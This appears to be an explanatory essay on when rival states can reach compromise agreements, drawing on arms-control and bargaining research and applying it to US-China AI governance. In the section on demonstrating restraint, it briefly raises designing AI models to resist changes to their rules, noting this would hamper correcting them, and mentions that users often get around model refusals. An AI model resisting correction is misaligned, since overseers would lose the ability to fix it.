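Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals become more likely to sign arms agreements when political change, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes one of them harder to predict. They don't need to trust each other more, as long as they become less sure of what they believed before.

Suppose a state gains 5 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats. Thorough inspections impose a burden of 1 and reduce the loss from cheating to 2.

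| Chance that the rival would cheat | Expected value without inspections | Expected value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −8.5 | −2.3 |

A state that is almost certain its rival will cheat refuses any deal. If a change of leader lowers its estimate of that chance to 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with thorough inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that expect compliance can rely on informal restraint. When they become less sure of each other, they hedge by writing their arrangement down and adding light monitoring, such as exchanges of information.

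Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more common than wars between states. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), an earlier version of the research, found that leadership changes and public unrest both made agreements more likely between 1816 and 2007. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations.

The main case is the 1987 US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles. At a meeting with President Reagan that September, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Three months later, the two countries signed a treaty with intrusive inspections. This fits the theory, although most changes of leader do not produce a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted a deal more than his predecessors had, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a more willing partner.

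If Vaynman is right, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to move gradually from light monitoring to inspections. Governments that expect each other to cheat would need intensive monitoring in their first real limit on AI, and the best time to propose one may be soon after a change of leader. But Buisseret and Bernhardt stress in *Re-election and Renegotiation* that a new government may not honour what its predecessor signed, as happened with the Paris climate agreement. A limit on AI agreed under one president would need a notice period long enough for other countries to respond if the next president withdraws.

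### Whether to accept the weak deal

A weak deal that makes a strong one less likely is still worth accepting if its present gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the drop in the chance of a strong deal multiplied by the value the strong deal would add.

Suppose a weak deal prevents 5 units of harm before a strong one could be ready, and a strong one would prevent another 40. Without the weak deal, the chance of a strong one is 30%.

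| Chance of a strong deal after signing the weak one | Effect on the expected value of the strong deal | Overall effect of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +2 | +7 |
| 20% | −4 | +1 |
| 10% | −8 | −3 |

In this example, negotiators should sign the weak deal unless they expect it to lower the chance of a strong one by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the weak deal makes a strong one more likely, they should sign even if it achieves nothing by itself.

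The Vienna Convention is an argument for signing a weak agreement. It prevented almost no harm directly, but it gave governments shared research and a place to negotiate, and they agreed on real limits within three years. The convention was only part of the reason. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer two months after governments adopted it, and that discovery might have led to a strong treaty anyway.

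The 1963 partial test ban is the strongest example of a compromise that made a fuller agreement less likely. Washington and Moscow had been only four inspections a year apart on a full ban, and the partial ban eased public pressure for one. Even so, signing may have been the better choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only because underground tests would continue, so a full ban would probably have failed in the Senate. If a full ban had only a 10% chance, the partial ban could have lowered it by at most 10 percentage points, and ending most fallout was a large gain.

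Trump let New START lapse in the hope of a stronger but uncertain agreement. Another year of limits without inspections would have been worth fairly little, but it is hard to see how it would have made a treaty with China less likely. The decision makes more sense if the limits themselves were a disadvantage, as they would be for a government that wanted more warheads to match both Russia and China.

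For AI, people disagree mostly about how much a weak deal would reduce the chance of a strong one. Hashim's objection to Anthropic's draft bill depends partly on how much a weak law would delay a stronger one. The US–China incident channel is an easier case because it doesn't limit anything, so neither government can plausibly present it as a substitute for limits. A ten-year treaty with a high compute cap would be riskier, because companies would invest assuming the cap would stay, and any member could block a stricter cap until the term ended.

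When negotiators weigh a weak deal against the chance of a stronger one later, they should count only strong deals that would arrive in time. If a strict AI treaty took 11 years to follow a framework convention, as Kyoto did, it might come after the models it was supposed to prevent. Losing the chance of a treaty that late would matter little, so a weak deal that helps now would be worth signing even if it made the later treaty much less likely.

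## Goals that no compromise can reach

A weak agreement can lead to a stronger one only if the parties can approach their goal in steps. Some goals bring no benefit until they are fully met, some can be achieved by only one party, and others depend on promises that nobody has reason to believe. But negotiators can also give up too early, because many goals that look impossible can be reached through a different kind of deal.

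### Half a step that achieves nothing

Suppose AI development has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe at any speed above 3, and a 5% chance at 3 or below. One government wants a speed of 10, and another cares only about the risk. If they compromise on 5, the first government gives up half the speed it wanted and the second gains nothing, because the chance of catastrophe is still 40%.

A deal at 3 may still be possible, but the cautious government would have to offer something other than speed in exchange, such as money or a trade concession. If it cannot offer enough, it should let the other government go at 10 and ask for something useful in return, rather than waste its bargaining power insisting on 5.

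The best reply is that nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, every reduction in speed lowers the risk.

| Speed | Chance of catastrophe if the threshold is known to be 3 | Chance if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |

When the threshold is uncertain, meeting at 5 removes half of the avoidable risk, so compromising makes sense again. But the uncertainty can make people less willing to do their share.

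Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. The students played five practice rounds in changing groups and then one round for money.

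Other groups faced a random loss between €10 and €20, a random threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both. A computerised spinning wheel set these numbers after the students bought their chips.

| What was uncertain | Average chips bought by a group | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | Eight avoided the loss |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | All ten avoided the loss |
| Threshold | 77.2 | None avoided it, and only one had any chance (7%) |
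| Both | 79.9 | None avoided it, and three had a chance (9%, 14% and 20%) |

When the threshold was known, a student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine had bought theirs, a student who bought none would lose €15, so buying the 15 chips was clearly better. In both groups that failed, a single member bought far fewer chips than promised.

When the threshold was uncertain, buying one more expensive chip for €1 reduced the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. That reduction was worth about €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the usual €0.05. The group as a whole gained €2 from the same chip, so each student wanted someone else to buy it. On average, students in these groups proposed a total of 166 chips, pledged almost 16 each and bought fewer than 8, and 82% of them bought less than they had pledged.

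Fear of a catastrophe can therefore keep members to an agreement, provided they know exactly what they must do to avoid it. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature enforcing the agreement. In the experiment, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it ruined cooperation.

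Later findings are less bleak. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups can cope with a small amount of uncertainty, but that behaviour changes sharply once the uncertainty passes a certain point. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, an extra expensive chip would pay for itself if the possible thresholds spanned about 16 chips instead of 100. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

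The number of players matters too. In a group of ten, each student paid €1 for a chip and got back a tenth of its €2 benefit. If only two players shared that benefit, each would get back the full €1. The United States and China might therefore cope with an uncertain threshold better than the students did, although a laboratory game with a €15 loss is a poor guide to how either government would behave.

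The uncertainty is far wider for AI than in the experiment. The first compute thresholds in the audit proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed span a ten-thousandfold range. Governments can agree on a number without knowing where the danger begins, so each can argue that a slightly higher limit would be just as safe. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries other reasons to comply that do not depend on knowing the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

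### A prize for one winner

Sometimes the parties want something that only one of them can have. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the problem with two states bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Each therefore expects $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if the whole $100 has to go to one state, the other would rather fight than get nothing.

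Fearon doubts that compromise is impossible in many disputes. States can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. It was physically possible for the candidates to reign in alternate years, but custom and domestic politics ruled this out, and probably nobody suggested it.

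Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a lottery can in principle replace a fight over any indivisible prize. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. If the prize is worth 100, the two states expect 48 and 32 from fighting. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both do better. But the loser could still fight instead of accepting the result. Powell concludes that the real obstacle in such disputes is that states cannot bind themselves to the outcome.

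*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one party could win a race for superintelligence. Taking turns does not help if the first turn gives a state lasting control. If the states held a lottery, the loser would have to stop its own development while it could still continue, and then trust the winner with power over it. The winner could offer a share of the profits, but it could stop paying once nobody was able to force it to continue. Payment in advance would avoid that problem but would not protect the loser from whatever the winner did next.

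Side payments can divide the income from superintelligence more easily than the power it gives. Two states could share that power by building the system together under joint control, so that neither gets it first, or they could agree that neither will build it. Both solutions need far more trust or inspection than a payment.

Winning the AI race may also be worth less than competing governments assume. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. They also cite a more recent argument by Fearon that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent. If that is right, a state could tolerate coming second, and ordinary compensation might be enough to make up for it.

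### Both sides cannot be ahead

Two countries can both become richer or safer, but they cannot both gain a lead over each other. Governments that care only about the size of their lead have nothing to bargain over, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Most governments also care about their own gains. A simple way to combine the two concerns is to subtract some fraction of the rival's gain from the state's own. A fraction of 0 means the state ignores its rival's gain, and a fraction of 1 means it cares only about the difference between their gains. The table shows how two states would value two deals if each valued the absence of a deal at 0.

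| Fraction of the rival's gain that each state subtracts | Both gain 5 | One gains 6, the other 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 and 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 2.8 and −0.8 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

The equal deal is worth having unless the states care only about the difference between their gains. The unequal deal fails once that difference makes up more than two-thirds of what they care about. Concern about relative gains thus makes governments insist on more equal terms well before it makes agreement impossible.

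Realists hold that states must watch their rivals' power because no world government protects them, and they claim that this concern often prevents cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts this for two states but argues that the concern matters much less when there are more. For example, a state might care only about its position relative to the average of nine others. If it and one partner each gain 5 from a deal while the rest gain nothing, the average of the other nine rises by about 0.6, so the state comes out about 4.4 ahead. In a world of two states, the same deal would leave its relative position unchanged.

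Powell argued, also in 1991, that the importance of relative gains depends on how much a government would lose by fighting a war. A government worries about a rival's extra strength if the rival could benefit from using it in a war. If the rival would lose more than it gained by fighting, its extra strength is much less threatening. Governments that want only prosperity may therefore seem to care about relative gains some of the time.

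In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated both arguments. Joseph Grieco, a realist, said that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist case instead of answering it, and that Powell had left out other reasons to fear a rival's gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, without using the assumptions Grieco disputed.

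Neither Snidal's reply nor Powell's is very reassuring about AI. Snidal expects the most trouble when two states are well ahead of the rest, as they are in AI. AI might also let the leading side fight a war with little loss to itself, and by Powell's argument the other side would then have good reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

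Even two governments that watch each other's gains closely can cooperate against a danger that threatens them equally. Avoiding an accidental war helps both without changing the gap between them. A pause in AI development is harder to agree on because it may let the country that is behind catch up, and the leader would count that as a loss even if the pause made everyone safer.

### Promises from a state that nobody can punish

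Fearon compares some rival states to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

A large, fast change in power creates a similar problem. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what two states are disputing, and the rising state's chance of winning it is about to jump from 60% to 90%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 32% of the total (a 40% chance of the remaining 80%). If it waits, the rising state could expect 72% from fighting and will accept no less, leaving the declining state at most 28%. In Powell's model, a declining state that cares mainly about the long run would attack now.

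If the rising state's chance rose to only 80%, the declining state could keep 36% and would do better to wait. It could also wait if the rise to 90% happened in several small steps, because it would never lose much at once. The rising state would promise a bigger share to avoid a war, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain this kind of power through AI. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, so the United States would want to convince rivals that American leaders would not use a decisive advantage to destroy other countries' independence.

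A public promise is easy to make. Breaking it would damage a country's reputation, but a state that dominated the world might not care. Voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary and won. Even a rival that trusted the current government would have to worry about the next one, or about how the same leaders would behave once they had so much power.

A government cannot prove its good faith by spending a lot of money, because an aggressive government would spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready, and it has more to gain from the delay than a peaceful one. Instead, the government must face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. In the basic model by Patell and Guest, such a penalty works only if it is at least as large as an aggressive government's total gain from domination.

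Some ordinary measures could add to the penalty. For example, Congress could demand a say before the president used force, though the wording would matter. A failed 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might be over in a day and involve no soldiers, so similar wording might not cover it. Patell and Guest also consider technical measures that would make an attack harder or more costly.

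| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI models | American models refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can often get around refusals, and rivals cannot be sure that no unrestricted model exists |
| Escrow | The United States keeps chips in another country and uses them remotely, and the host seizes or destroys them after an attack | The loss may be too small, or the United States may take the chips back by force |
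| Active shields | Weapons fire only in response to an attack, or only within a set area | The rest of the arsenal may still be enough for an attack, and either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike shuts down important American systems, such as military data centres | A false alarm could leave the country exposed, and it could build new systems without the trigger |

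Patell and Guest call the last three speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. The restrictions would also have to carry over from one generation of AI to the next, since a restricted model could help build an unrestricted one. Designers might prevent this by making models resist changes to their rules, but that would make it harder to correct a model whose rules turned out to be wrong.

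Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure what will happen. It might see a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get that advantage, and a 50% chance that American leaders would then use it to destroy the rival, for a combined risk of 12.5%. Measures that halved the last of these chances would cut the combined risk to about 6%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

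Partial reassurance about how a dominant state would behave can prevent a war, but it does not give a rival a guarantee. No known measure can satisfy a government that insists on certainty.

Fearon mentions another solution, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly slow down or share its technology. That would make its promises easier to believe, but it would have to give up part of its lead.

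### Agreements that are wrong to sign

A party may also refuse a deal that would serve its interests because it considers the terms immoral. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, in his 2010 book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one based on cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should often accept less justice for the sake of peace, but should refuse a rotten compromise whatever the consequences.

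One of Margalit's examples is the promise Britain and the United States made at Yalta in 1945 to return Soviet citizens to Stalin. Many did not want to go, and some were killed or sent to labour camps. Margalit also condemns the Munich agreement of 1938, mainly because it was made with Hitler, whose Nazism he regards as an attack on morality itself. For the same reason, he defends Britain's wartime alliance with Stalin, although Stalin's regime was also monstrous.

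One objection is that refusing a deal has victims too. At Yalta, British and American officials worried that the Red Army might not return thousands of their soldiers it had freed from German prison camps. Margalit also discusses the protection of slavery in the US Constitution. If the northern states had rejected that protection in 1787, the southern states might have formed a separate country and kept slavery there. The refusal would not have freed the people they enslaved, although a northern country with no duty to return fugitives might have helped some of them escape.

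Margalit's position depends on the difference between taking part in cruelty and failing to prevent it. Officials who put people on trains to the Soviet Union shared responsibility for what happened to them, but if they had refused, they would not have been responsible in the same way for Stalin's treatment of other prisoners. A firm rule also discourages blackmail, because a tyrant gains less by threatening hostages when the other side will not trade. But the rule becomes very hard to defend if refusing a deal makes millions of deaths much more likely.

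Margalit's test would seldom rule out an entire AI agreement. A cap on AI training agreed with a repressive government does not set up or maintain its repression. Giving that government surveillance models in return for its signature might do so, as might promising to hand over dissidents who had exposed secret data centres. Negotiators could usually offer something else. A person who objects to any agreement with such a government, however harmless the terms, applies a stricter rule than Margalit's.

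### Which AI aims can be reconciled

These obstacles affect the main aims in AI politics very differently. A government's aims can change when its beliefs change. For example, a government that comes to see superintelligence as too dangerous may stop wanting to build it.

| Aim | Can a compromise reach it? | Main condition or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication | Yes | Governments must agree on what to report, and answer when called |
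| A shared safety minimum | Yes | It must be strict enough to reduce the danger, and members must be able to check it |
| A complete halt | Only if governments or companies that want superintelligence change their aims | It excludes both supremacy through superintelligence and unrestricted release |
| National supremacy | No | It excludes the same aim for any rival |
| Unrestricted open release | No | It excludes any rule that keeps dangerous models out of public hands |

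Crisis communication is the easiest because it limits nothing, and the United States and China have already agreed to a channel in outline.

A shared safety minimum is harder to set by compromise. Side payments or separate terms can make up for uneven costs, but they don't help determine how strict the minimum has to be. If protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service requires ten security measures, a treaty that requires five may add to companies' costs without protecting the model. A minimum is therefore most useful when each step helps by itself, as with reporting incidents or testing for known dangers.

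People who want a complete halt cannot get it by compromising with developers. If safe superintelligence needs ten years of research, a one-year pause followed by a race might leave most of the danger. A longer pause could become acceptable if both governments feared losing control more than losing the race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Until then, supporters of a halt can still bargain for a slower pace or preparations that would make a later halt easier, such as a register of chips.

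Unrestricted open release conflicts with a halt and with many versions of a safety minimum. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) cannot recall the copies. Governments could allow open release below a certain level of capability, or after a delay that gives defenders time to prepare. Many supporters of open models might accept such limits, but they would be giving up unrestricted release.

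National supremacy is the goal that leaves the least room for agreement, because the American and Chinese governments cannot both dominate AI. However, some officials who talk about winning may mainly fear what would happen if the other side won. If both governments have that fear, an agreement that prevented either from gaining decisive power could give both what they need, provided each could verify that the other was complying.
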